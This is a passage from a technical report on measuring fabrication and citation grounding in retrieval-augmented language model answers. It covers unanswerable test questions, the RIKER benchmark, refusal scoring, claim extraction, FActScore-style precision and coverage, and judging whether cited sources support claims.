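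The trained model outperformed the 14 others in the comparison, with a provenance score of 51.21 against 44.55 for the next best. It still sometimes left factual sentences without a triple or pointed to a sentence on the right topic that did not contain the fact. When the researchers checked only whether it cited the right documents, ignoring sentence numbers and relations, its score rose to 92.43. Checking only source identifiers can therefore give a high score even when nearly half of the finer detail is wrong. The researchers also caution that correct provenance does not guarantee an accurate statement.

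They also trained a version of the model with only the reward for correct triples, removing the reward for resembling the reference answer. Its provenance score rose from 51.21 to 60.32, but ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 57.25 to 38.72, and the judges' average fell from 3.14 to 2.71. Choosing between the two versions by provenance score alone would therefore have meant picking the one with the worse answers.

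## Choosing test questions that give the model room to fabricate

How often a model fabricates depends partly on what the evaluator asks it. The model can do well by copying the answer when the evidence contains all of it, but when part is missing, the model has to either indicate the gap or fill it. A test set made only of answerable questions therefore measures how well a model finds and reports facts, but reveals little about what it does when information is missing. Users often ask about things that aren't in the documents because they don't know what the documents contain.

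### Five kinds of question

A test set should include at least the five kinds of questions below. In each example, the model receives record r7, which lists $11.8 million for 2023 and $12.4 million for 2024.

| Evidence | Example question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Present | What was revenue in 2024? | $12.4 million, citing r7 |
| Absent | How many people did the company employ in 2024? | The records do not contain this |
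| Partial | How much did revenue rise in 2024, and why? | It rose by $0.6 million, citing r7, but the records give no reason |
| In conflict | What was revenue in 2024? (A second record, r8, gives $12.9 million.) | Both figures with their sources, or the newer one if it is a correction |
| Nonexistent entity | What was the revenue of the company's Norwegian subsidiary? (It has none.) | The records contain no such subsidiary |

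Questions that the sources answer only in part are the closest match to the revenue example, where the model invented a cause. A full answer and a full refusal are both wrong, so the evaluator has to write down in advance which parts the evidence covers. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot evaluation of such questions, scores the answers part by part.

Conflicting sources need their own label too. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) sorts evidence into three states, which call for an answer, a refusal or a report of the conflict. It argues that answering confidently from contradictory documents is a different failure from answering with no evidence. The right response also depends on why the sources disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), which had expert annotators label the type of conflict in search results, gives the example of how many people have been on the International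 Space Station. That number changes over time, so the model should prefer recent sources. If two audits disagree about the same year's revenue, no such rule applies, and the model should report both figures.

*HopRefusalBench* (2026) includes questions with a false premise and questions that leave out a necessary detail. "Why did revenue fall in 2024?" has a false premise because r7 shows that revenue rose, so the model should correct the premise. "What was revenue?" leaves out the year, so the model should ask which year the user means or give both figures.

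### Making questions that the evidence cannot answer

The simplest method is to take an answerable question and remove the passages that answer it. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) did this for 400 questions in each of three datasets and counted refusals, wrong answers, and answers that were still correct. With the better of two search methods, the system refused 82.8% of the time on average and answered wrongly 8.3% of the time, leaving about 9% correct.

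To score those correct answers, the evaluator has to search the remaining evidence. Another passage may still contain the answer, in which case the question was answerable. Or the model may have remembered the answer, in which case presenting it as if it came from the evidence is a fabrication under this report's definition.

Deleting a single fact gives a tighter comparison. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes unsolvable linguistic puzzles by deleting one example from solvable ones, so the two versions differ only in that example. An evaluator could do the same with r7 by deleting the 2024 figure and keeping the 2023 one. If the model answers correctly from the full record but gives $11.8 million for 2024 from the shortened one, it has failed to detect that the 2024 figure is missing. A later section covers similar edits that test whether a model used a source.

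The "unanswerable" labels need checking, but a model is an unreliable checker. In *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) had a judge model check training examples labeled as having no answer in their passages. It flagged 20.4% of the labels as wrong. It also flagged 23.5% of the labels on examples from which they had removed the answer passage. They concluded that most of the flags were the judge's mistakes and that only about 5% of the labels were wrong.

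Published test sets also become less useful over time. *RefusalBench* (2025) generates new questions because models can memorise or overfit a fixed set.

### RIKER: writing the facts before the documents

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, deals with both labelling and memorisation by starting from the answers. The method, called RIKER, has four steps:

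1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, leases and the relations between them.
2. It turns the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations using templates. No language model takes part. The same people recur across documents, so an agent who closed a lease may also have a staff evaluation.
3. It generates questions from the database, which also shows what the documents leave out.
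4. It scores each answer against the database with fixed rules, such as an exact match or a comparison of two lists.

A new random seed produces new documents and questions of the same kind, so memorising an old set doesn't help. Roig tested four models on four separately generated sets of documents. The accuracy of the two best models varied by 1.5 percentage points across the sets, and the weakest model's varied by 6.1.

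The questions have twelve levels:

| Levels | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L01–L04 | Find a fact in one document | The monthly rent in a lease |
| L05–L10 | Combine facts from several documents | How many leases a landlord has |
| L11 | Recognise that an entity appears in no document | The correct answer is "Unknown" |
| L12 | Recognise that a document lacks an optional detail | The pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause |

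RIKER reports grounding and fabrication separately. Grounding is the share of L01–L04 questions that the model answers correctly. Fabrication is the error rate on L11 and L12. Errors on L05–L10 count towards neither, because they can come from bad arithmetic or a missed document.

The L11 questions give the clearest evidence of invention. They use plausible names from the unused part of the list that supplied the real names, so any specific answer about them must be made up. An error on L12 is harder to interpret because the model may have copied the pet deposit from a different lease. The combined fabrication rate doesn't distinguish invention from copying.

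In Roig's first study, only about 10% of the questions were of these two kinds. The smallest set had 110 questions, which left about 11 to measure fabrication. One model, Qwen3-Next-80B, had a fabrication rate of 40.9% on that set and 9.6% on a larger one with longer context. Roig suspects the small number of questions explains the difference. A follow-up used 150 questions with answers and 150 without. An even split is better when fabrication is the main concern.

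### The 172-billion-token study

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) applied RIKER to 35 open-weight models with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. The runs used about 172 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. All 35 models answered questions on about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also did so on 128,000, and 11 on 200,000. Each model ran at four temperature settings (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0), which control how randomly it chooses each word, with eight runs per configuration.

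At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air scored 91.47% on grounding and Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.18%, so they would look about equal on a test made only of answerable questions. But GLM 4.5 Air's fabrication rate was 3.37%, while Llama 3.1 70B's was 49.50%.

Each of those four scores is the model's best on that measure across temperatures and hardware, so a model's two scores may come from different runs. The contrast held when Roig instead used the configuration that gave each model its best overall accuracy. GLM 4.5 Air then had 91.07% grounding and 5.75% fabrication, and Llama 3.1 70B had 89.95% and 53.04%.

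Models that find facts well usually fabricate less. Across the 35 models, the correlation between the published grounding and fabrication scores at best overall accuracy is about −0.7. Roig concludes that grounding and resistance to fabrication are distinct abilities, but calling them "weakly correlated" understates the relationship. Some exceptions to this pattern are very large, though, and an evaluator can't tell from the grounding score whether a given model is one of them.

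Fabrication also increased with document length. At 32,000 tokens, the lowest fabrication rate was 1.19%, for GLM 4.5, and the median was around 25%. At 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 models had a rate below 10%, and GLM 4.6 had risen from 7.04% to 69.53%. An evaluator should therefore test with as much text as the real system will supply. Temperature made less difference. Roig compared a temperature of 0 with the three higher settings in 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. The lowest fabrication rate was at 0 in 42 combinations and at a higher setting in the other 48.

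These rates apply to English business documents and to models available in late 2025. Roig did not test proprietary models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, and no one had replicated the results with a different method. The rates are also for questions designed to have no answer, so a 25% fabrication rate doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary answers contain fabrications.

### What short answers leave unmeasured

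RIKER's questions specify the form of the answer, for example "Reply with only the number" or a last line that begins "Final answer:". A program can therefore score very large numbers of responses without a judge model, but it scores only the final answer.

Suppose a RIKER question asks for the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. A model could invent an explanation, such as that the landlord banned pets after a previous tenant's dog damaged the carpets, and still end with the correct "Final answer: N/A". Like the field checks in the previous section, RIKER's fabrication rate counts invented answers but misses invented explanations. A question that asks for only a number wouldn't reveal them either, because it leaves the model no room to explain.

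RIKER also has no questions about conflicting sources, because its documents never contradict one another. Roig put every document in the prompt, so the results don't cover what happens when a search component returns the wrong ones.

An evaluator could keep RIKER's documents and database but ask for a paragraph instead of a number. The evaluator could still check the paragraph's claims against the database, but someone would have to pick them out first.

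### Scoring refusals

Abstention, or declining to answer, needs two scores: the share of unanswerable questions the model declines, which should be high, and the share of answerable questions it declines, which should be low.

The table shows why both are necessary. It uses an invented test with 75 answerable and 25 unanswerable questions.

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | F1 for refusing | F1 for answering |
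|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 25 of 25 (100%) | 75 of 75 (100%) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always answers | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 75 (0%) | 0 | 0.86 |
| Refuses selectively | 20 of 25 (80%) | 3 of 75 (4%) | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The model that always refuses gets a perfect score in the first column and is useless. The last two columns combine precision and recall. Let *R* be the questions the model refused and *U* the unanswerable ones. For refusing,

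precision = |*R* ∩ *U*| / |*R*|, recall = |*R* ∩ *U*| / |*U*|, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score for answering uses the same formulas with the questions the model answered and the answerable ones.

A single F1 score can still mislead. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) told models to write "No answer" when the context lacked sufficient evidence, and reports F1 scores above 0.88 for three of them. To interpret those scores, a reader needs to know the mix of questions and whether the scores are for answering or refusing. In the invented test, a model that never refuses already gets an F1 score of 0.86 for answering.

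Kirouane and Petrocheilos report refusal rates on both answerable and unanswerable questions in HERA, a Greek benchmark in which 1,234 of 4,946 questions are unanswerable. Training a model to cite sources and abstain raised its refusal rate from 1.2% to 30.5% on unanswerable questions and from 0.4% to 3.4% on answerable ones. Because HERA has three times as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, this came to about 361 more correct refusals and 112 more wrong ones. They still describe abstention as unsolved, since the trained model answered most of the questions it should have refused.

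Refusals also affect the accuracy score. The trained model was correct on 66.9% of the answerable questions it attempted, but on only 64.3% of all answerable questions. Reporting only the first figure rewards a model for skipping hard questions.

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (Song, Sim and Bhardwaj, 2024) defines a measure called Trust-Score, which combines scores for refusal, answer correctness and citation quality. The refusal score penalises a model both for answering when it should refuse and for refusing when it should answer. The correctness score ignores any expected claim that the documents do not support, so a model gets no credit for supplying one from memory.

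Slides by DeCLaRe Lab, the group behind the measure, illustrate the problem with a question about where Barack Obama was born. The three documents give his date of birth, his mother's age and his move to Indonesia, but not his birthplace. The model answers that he was born in Hawaii on August 4, 1961, and cites the first document. Hawaii is correct, but the model should have refused because the documents support only the date in its answer.

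These refusal scores don't cover the rest of what the model writes. In "The records do not give a reason for the rise, though r7 points to demand in Asia", the model correctly refuses and then fabricates. A program that looks for refusal phrases would mark this answer as correct, so the evaluator also has to check the prose of refusals.

### Human labels on real search results

With generated documents, the correct answers are certain, but real search results are messier. For *GaRAGe*, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had professional annotators review 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 passages from the web and from private collections such as company emails. The annotators labelled each passage by whether it answered the question, gave related information, was outdated, was irrelevant or was of unknown value. They then used the relevant passages to write a full answer with citations,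 or wrote a refusal for the 427 questions where the evidence was too poor.

The 11 models in the test rarely refused those 427 questions, which lacked enough evidence. GPT-4o did best, refusing 31.1% of them, while Mistral refused 5.2%. No model refused more than 3.3% of the questions that had enough evidence, so nearly all the errors came from answering too readily. The models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Each was tested once, with GPT-4o as the judge.

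The best models in RIKER did much better than this on questions without an answer. One likely reason is that RIKER's made-up names appear nowhere in the documents, whereas a search usually returns passages on the right topic that lack the specific answer, and these give a model more material to build an answer from. This is only a guess, because the models and scoring methods also differ, but it is a good reason to include questions that the retrieved passages almost answer, as well as questions about made-up names. GaRAGe doesn't cover questions with false premises, because its annotators removed them.

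The passage labels also show that some fully supported answers rely on irrelevant passages. Sorodoc and colleagues had the judge check every sentence of each answer against the evidence. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, 81.1% of answers were fully supported when the judge could use any retrieved passage, compared with 67.8% when it could use only the relevant ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 62.9% and 56.2%. A user who asks for a company's current chief executive could get the previous one's name, fully supported by an old press release. To catch this, the evaluator has to record which passages are relevant and current before checking the answer against them.

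## Splitting the narration into claims

The revenue narration is one sentence with one citation, and it combines correct figures with an invented cause. A single verdict on the sentence would either reject the correct figures or accept the invented cause. Evaluators therefore split the prose into claims small enough to check separately against r7.

### From prose to a list of claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method in which a language model works through an answer sentence by sentence. The first four steps below follow Claimify's, and a person can also do them by hand.

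1. Split the answer into sentences, keeping the question and the neighbouring sentences as context.
2. Mark text that nobody could check, such as opinions ("an encouraging year") and procedural remarks ("here is a summary"). If a sentence also contains something checkable, keep that part.
3. Replace pronouns, partial names and relative dates with what they stand for. "It rose last year" becomes "The company's revenue rose in 2024".
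4. Split compound statements until each claim contains one assertion.
5. Give each claim the citation of the sentence it came from.

The last step comes from *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which requires each claim to have exactly the same citations as the sentence it came from. In the revenue example, this step attaches r7 to the claim about Asia. Without this step, the claim would have no source, and an evaluator might mistake it for a background remark.

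Deciding which sentences contain a checkable claim takes practice. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators sort 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a factual claim. The annotators' agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An evaluator looking for fabrications should keep sentences that might contain a claim. "Thanks to strong leadership" sounds like an opinion, but it gives a cause that r7 does not contain.

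Some sentences can be read in more than one way. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context doesn't show which is meant, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. This avoids checking the wrong claim, but anything invented in that sentence also goes unchecked. The evaluator should read the dropped sentences and report how many there were.

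Splitting a sentence can create unclear references. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) split a sentence about Albert Einstein's work on relativity and his Nobel Prize. The second claim began with "He", so a program had to put the name back.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) adds filters for redundant and irrelevant claims. Removing redundant claims stops a model from raising its score by restating a correct figure. The relevance filter is riskier here because it could discard an invented aside that is irrelevant to the question but may still mislead the reader.

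Models split narration into claims fairly well but not perfectly. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* compared extracted claims with human-written ones for 635 sentences. The best setup used Gemini-3-Pro, resolved references first and handled one sentence at a time. It scored 81.8 out of 100 on word overlap, a measure that penalises harmless rewording as well as real mistakes.

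### FActScore and the four revenue claims

Scoring text by its individual facts became common with *FActScore* (2023). Let *A* be the set of claims in an answer and *C* the source. The answer's score is

*f* = (number of claims in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of claims in *A*).

A model's score is the average of *f* over the prompts it responds to. *OpenFActScore* (2025) states three assumptions behind the measure: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Under the second assumption, an invented cause lowers the score no more than a wrong year does.

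The revenue sentence gives four claims:

| Claim | What r7 contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $12.4 million in 2024 | The same figure | Yes |
| Revenue was $11.8 million in 2023 | The same figure | Yes |
| Revenue rose 5.1% from 2023 to 2024 | Two figures that give 5.1% | Yes, by calculation |
| Revenue rose because of demand in Asia | No reason for the rise | No |

Three of the four have support, so the score is 75%. Other ways of handling the same sentence give very different scores.

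| Rule | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all four claims and allow the calculation | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Require every number to appear in r7 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Leave out calculated figures | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Leave out the phrase beginning with "because" | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Add "The company had revenue in 2023" and the same for 2024 | 6 | 5 | 83% |

The last rule raises the score by eight points without adding anything a reader would want to know. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" yields one claim for each state, but someone could also extract "California exists". They therefore leave atomicity, the requirement that claims be as small as possible, out of their evaluation.

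The evaluator should settle the rules for extracting claims before reading any answers, and publish them with the score. The list of claims should include calculated figures and statements about causes, since a reader may rely on either. Two systems' scores are comparable only if the evaluator used the same extraction rules for both.

### What extraction loses

An extractor can also change what a sentence means. In these invented examples, every claim on the right could be true while the sentence on the left is false or unsupported.

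| What is lost | Sentence in the narration | Claims after extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Revenue rose because the company cut prices. | Revenue rose. The company cut prices. |
| Comparison | Revenue grew faster than costs. | Revenue grew. Costs grew. |
| Hedge | Demand in Asia probably did not help. | Demand in Asia did not help. |
| Scope | Revenue was $12.4 million in every region. | Revenue was $12.4 million. |
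| Implication | A new chief executive arrived. Revenue then rose. | A new chief executive arrived. Revenue rose. |

The splitting rules can themselves remove causal links. Tran and colleagues treat a claim as too large if it contains an adverbial clause, and their repair program splits it there. "Because the company cut prices" is an adverbial clause, so in the earlier case where r7 also records a price cut, both halves would pass without a check on the causal link between them.

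One of their quality checks measures the share of names, dates and numbers in the original sentence that appear in at least one extracted claim. It does not count "because", so the score can be 100% even when the claims omit the causal link.

Hedges disappear in a similar way. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) studied models that condense text into facts for an assistant's memory. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini never kept "probably", "may" or "might", though they kept markers of hearsay such as "reportedly" more often. Claim extraction for an evaluation uses different instructions, but the task is similar enough that an evaluator should check for the same problem. Dropped hedges can also cause false alarms. If a record gives Asian demand as a possible reason and the narration repeats the hedge, an extractor that drops "possible" turns a faithful sentence into an unsupported claim.

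Later methods try to keep more of the context. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) notes that FActScore and SAFE, a successor that checks claims through Google searches, struggle with ambiguous references because they judge each claim alone. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) addresses the problem of scope, using the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". Some methods split this sentence into fragments that make little sense alone, while others keep it whole, so a wrong year causes the entire claim to fail.

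TriQua stores a core statement (France has a population of 64.5 million) with separate qualifiers for the date and for what the figure excludes. Each part counts as one unit, so a claim with only the year wrong scores two out of three. Causes can also be qualifiers, which would let an evaluator accept that revenue rose but reject the stated reason.

In a test on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores were closer to human scores than those of two rival methods, whichever of five models was used. The improvement was small. With the largest Qwen model, TriQua's average error was 0.082, against 0.085 and 0.090 for the rivals.

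Implications are harder to preserve because they can depend on several sentences. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite summaries of books and television episodes with the events in the wrong order. In one story, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy then goes out with John. The altered version puts Amy's outing with John first, so it appears to have provoked the violence, even though each event is still true on its own.

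FActScore did barely better than chance at distinguishing the two versions, scoring 50.45 on a ranking measure where chance is 50. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, did better when it judged the whole text at once, but still scored only 64.23. Zheng and colleagues then built a method that also checks the order of events, which scored over 8% higher than existing claim-by-claim methods. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, and current models may be better at judging whole texts. But a stronger model would not help a method that checks each event separately, because the error is in the order of the events.

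Splitting too little is also a mistake. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker tended to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

One safeguard is to judge each original sentence as well as its claims. If the claims all pass but the sentence fails, the extractor has probably lost something. Metropolitansky and Larson similarly test for missing context by writing a second version of the claim with as much context as possible and checking whether the verdict changes. In their example, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence calling him the architect of an immigration policy. A search could find a building architect named Miller and confirm the short version.

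### Comparing the prose with the declared fields

A list of claims makes it possible to close the gap in the field checks. Those checks begin with what the model declared, so they miss anything it left out of the fields. The evaluator can instead begin with the prose:

1. Extract every entity, number and relation from the prose. Relations include causes, comparisons, rankings and changes over time.
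2. Look for each one in the declared fields, matching its meaning as well as its value. A declared 12.4 for 2024 does not match a 12.4 that the prose gives for 2023.
3. Calculate the undeclared share, which is the number of items missing from the fields divided by the number of items in the prose.
4. Send the undeclared items on for a decision about support.

The revenue answer's fields contain only the value 12.4 and the source r7. The year 2024 comes from the question, so the evaluator can treat 12.4 as the declared figure for that year.

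| Type | Items in the prose | Declared | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | Asia | 0 | 1 |
| Numbers | $12.4 million in 2024, $11.8 million in 2023, 5.1% | 1 | 2 |
| Relations | The rise from 2023 to 2024, the cause of the rise | 0 | 2 |

The field score did not cover five of the six items (83%) because they were undeclared. Only the material about Asia is invented; the earlier revenue figure, the growth rate and the rise are all supported, so the 83% is not a fabrication rate. If the model declared every name and number, the undeclared share would fall to 33%, but both relations would still be undeclared. The evaluator should therefore report the share for each type of item. In VERITYGATE, this kind of check would have flagged the claim about "general purchases" that passed with empty fields.

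*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) shows how a program can check some relations once a model has extracted them. The paper's reports explain predictions made from several kinds of patient data, some of which may be missing. The program flags any use of missing data as evidence. It checks claims that one kind of data raised or lowered the prediction against the sign of that data's calculated contribution. It also checks rankings against the sizes of the contributions, and statements of confidence against the system's measured uncertainty.

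The program can only check relations that someone has defined. While reading the reports, the annotators found a type of error that was not on the original list, where a report described data as unavailable when the system had it. An evaluator should read a sample of answers to look for relations that the extraction rules do not cover.

### An audit that starts from the numbers in the prose

In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) checked every number in a model's explanations. Their model estimates how much taking advanced mathematics would change a US student's probability of enrolling in a four-year college, and then explains the estimate. The explanation has to match a decomposition, a list of amounts that add up to the estimate. The table gives the list for one student.

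| Part of the estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average effect across students | 0.2289 |
| Type of school | −0.0463 |
| The student's mathematics score | −0.0409 |
| Family background | +0.0382 |
| Educational expectations | +0.0306 |
| Mathematics score combined with school climate | −0.0156 |
| Part the method cannot explain | +0.0201 |
| Estimate for this student | 0.2150 |

The audit has three main rules for the text. The amounts must add up to the stated estimate, each factor the explanation cites must appear with the student's value and its contribution, and every number in the prose must trace to the decomposition. A number the model invented would fail the third rule whether or not the model had declared it.

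For 1,834 students whose data the model had not trained on, 98.8% of explanations passed the audit. Pan and colleagues found no invented quantities among the failures, which were minor slips such as a word for "raises" beside a small negative contribution. The pass rate owes a lot to the training examples, which had all passed the same audit and could interpret the numbers only with phrases generated from the statistical model. A general-purpose model writing freely would probably do worse. The audit's rules also may not exclude a reason with no number in it, such as a supportive teacher.

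An explanation can also pass by faithfully reporting a wrong estimate. Pan and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. With a realistic, noisy estimator, 99.8% of explanations still passed, but in the setting where the course benefited nearly everyone, the model recommended it to every student it would harm.

### Calculated numbers

A rule that every number must trace to the evidence needs an exception for arithmetic, or it would reject the 5.1% growth rate. The simplest exception is to accept a figure if recalculating it from the inputs named in the sentence gives the same result. The revenue sentence names both inputs, and (12.4 − 11.8) / 11.8 = 0.0508, which rounds to 5.1%.

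The formula matters as well as the inputs. Dividing the same increase by the 2024 figure gives 4.8%, so a program that accepts any ratio of numbers in r7 would pass "revenue rose 4.8%". Accidental matches are more likely in a longer record, because twenty figures form 380 ordered pairs and each pair gives a percentage change. The evaluator should record the formula and inputs for each calculated claim, and treat the figure as unresolved if the prose doesn't make both clear.

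### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

A sentence can take a number from the evidence and still use it incorrectly. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in research papers written by AI agents. They used a public benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen research problems, with each attempt producing a paper and experiment files. Annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions.

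| Label | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the result described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value exists, but belongs to a different result | 47 |
| Not found | No file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 came from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate this share at 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the eligible numbers in the papers. Some papers gave a standard deviation as a mean, reported the baseline's result as the new method's, or presented one run as the average of several. The other six were not found in the saved results, but they were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a figure without saving it.

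Searching the files for each value is a poor test for these errors, as it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting. The allowed-number list in VERITYGATE has the same weakness.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten nearby wrong values. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the original number only if its labels match well enough and match better than those for all ten wrong values.

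Annotators judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers traceable, or 92%. But the program certified only about a quarter of the claims, and an estimated 57% of the uncertified claims in the held-out sample were traceable too. Calling an uncertified number a fabrication would therefore be wrong more often than right, so an evaluator should report it as "not verified".

The labels are fairly reliable. Two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48 claims they both labelled, although one had first corrected four labels that broke the written rules. The 81% comes from only 53 unsupported numbers, and the agents had far more results to draw on than a typical question-answering prompt contains. A single record like r7 has fewer wrong figures to choose from, but the check still has to compare the year and the measure as well as the value.

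### Claim precision and coverage

FActScore measures precision and ignores what an answer leaves out. An evaluator who also wants to know how much of the evidence the answer reports needs a second measure:

claim precision = supported claims in the narration / all claims in the narration

coverage = relevant facts that the narration states correctly / all relevant facts in the evidence

F1 combines the two as it did for refusals, with coverage in place of recall.

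Suppose the user had asked how revenue changed between 2023 and 2024, and the evaluator had listed the two annual figures as the relevant facts. The full narration would have 75% precision and 100% coverage, while the reply "$12.4 million in 2024 [r7]" would have 100% precision and 50% coverage. Both would have full coverage for the original question, which asked only about 2024. The evaluator should therefore list the relevant facts for each question before reading the answers.

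That list is hard to write for most documents because someone has to decide what matters. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* avoids the problem by using Formula 1 timing data. A program calculates the facts that an explanation of a racing decision should cover, such as the laps on which a driver stopped, the tyre changes and the finishing position. The benchmark has 7,253 decisions from 157 races, and the comparison of models used a sample of 207.

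The most precise frontier model mentioned earlier, which covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts, was Grok 4.3 answering in Portuguese. The table compares it with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model and language | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3, Portuguese | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Portuguese | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3, English | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
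| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |

In Portuguese, Grok ranked first of six models on precision and last on F1, while Claude ranked last on precision and first on F1. GPT-5.5 was very close behind Grok on precision, at 0.886. In English, Claude was the most precise and Grok had the best F1. Part of the difference comes from length, because Grok averaged 8.9 claims per answer in English and 4.3 in Portuguese. A content filter also blocked about a third of Grok's English questions, so its English scores cover fewer questions.

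The reversal is much larger in Portuguese than in English, but in all three languages tested, ranking the models by precision gives a different order than ranking them by F1. When five models were prompted to include every supportable fact, their average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

The extractor recognises only certain types of fact, so an answer with unsupported details can still get a perfect precision score. One model, asked about a driver who held off a rival to protect a teammate, named the teammate as Verstappen and said the move caused a swing in the title fight. Neither detail was in the data, but the extractor didn't recognise either type of fact, so the answer got a perfect precision score. In the revenue example, an extractor that recognised only years, amounts and growth rates would also miss the invented cause.

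Few subjects have a complete list of facts like this one. SAFE instead sets a target number of supported facts and lowers the score of answers that fall short, but someone has to choose the target. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) extracts claims from the source documents as well as the answer. Its interface shows readers which claims in the answer lack support and which claims in the sources the answer omits. An evaluator could use the omitted claims to estimate coverage, after checking which are relevant to the question.

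An evaluation beforehand is still necessary with that interface. In a study with 26 researchers, the interface lowered their trust in the model's answers, but they relied on the model's text as much as before when editing it.

### Answers with no checkable claims

Some answers produce an empty list of claims, which makes precision zero divided by zero. Software may convert this to a perfect score or a zero without warning. Suppose 80 of 100 answers contain claims and have an average precision of 90%. Counting the other 20 as perfect gives 92%, while counting them as failures gives 72%. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) recommends reporting that an answer has no checkable claims instead of scoring it as perfectly supported.

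The evaluator should exclude these answers from the precision average, state how many there are, and sort them by cause. The model may have declined to answer or written only opinion, or the extractor may have dropped an ambiguous sentence or failed to run. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* excludes from the claim scores any reports that its extractor could not process, and publishes the failure rate. In the Formula 1 study, some extraction requests failed because the software sent too many at once. The scoring program recorded them as zeros, which briefly reversed a ranking of the models.

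For the invented set of 100 answers, a useful report would be "90% precision on 80 answers with claims; 14 refusals, 4 answers with only opinion, and 2 extraction failures". The evaluator should rerun the two failures before publishing the score.

Many refusals contain a claim that an evaluator can check. For example, "Record r7 gives no reason for the rise" is correct here, but "Record r7 does not give revenue for 2023" would be false. An extractor that labels every refusal as procedural text would miss that error, so the list of claims should include statements about what the evidence lacks.

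## Judging whether the cited source supports each claim

Once the evaluator has a list of claims, each with the citation from its sentence, they must decide whether the cited source supports each one. A person can do this for a small sample, but evaluators use a judge model for thousands of claims.

### One claim and one source

A source supports a claim if a reader who accepts the source must also accept the claim. Researchers call this relation entailment. In practice, the decision takes five steps:

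1. Read the claim in its restated form.
2. Check that the source covers the same company, year and measure.
3. Ignore anything known from elsewhere. If the source leaves out a fact, it does not support that fact.
4. Allow calculations and short inferences that any careful reader would make.
5. Record one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

Only "supported" is a pass, but the difference between the other two verdicts helps find the cause of a failure. "Revenue fell in 2024 [r7]" contradicts r7, so the model probably misread the record. The record does not mention demand in Asia, so that material came from somewhere else.

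The third step applies even to common knowledge. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) required a source for every statement about the outside world, including "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact obvious to one reader may be new to another. They exempted only statements a system makes about itself and questions it asks the user.

### Claims that need several sources

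When a claim cites several sources, the judge should read them all as one text and test the claim against that. For example, if the 2023 and 2024 revenue figures are in two separate records, the claim that revenue rose 5.1% follows from the two together but from neither alone. Testing the claim against each record separately would wrongly reject it both times.

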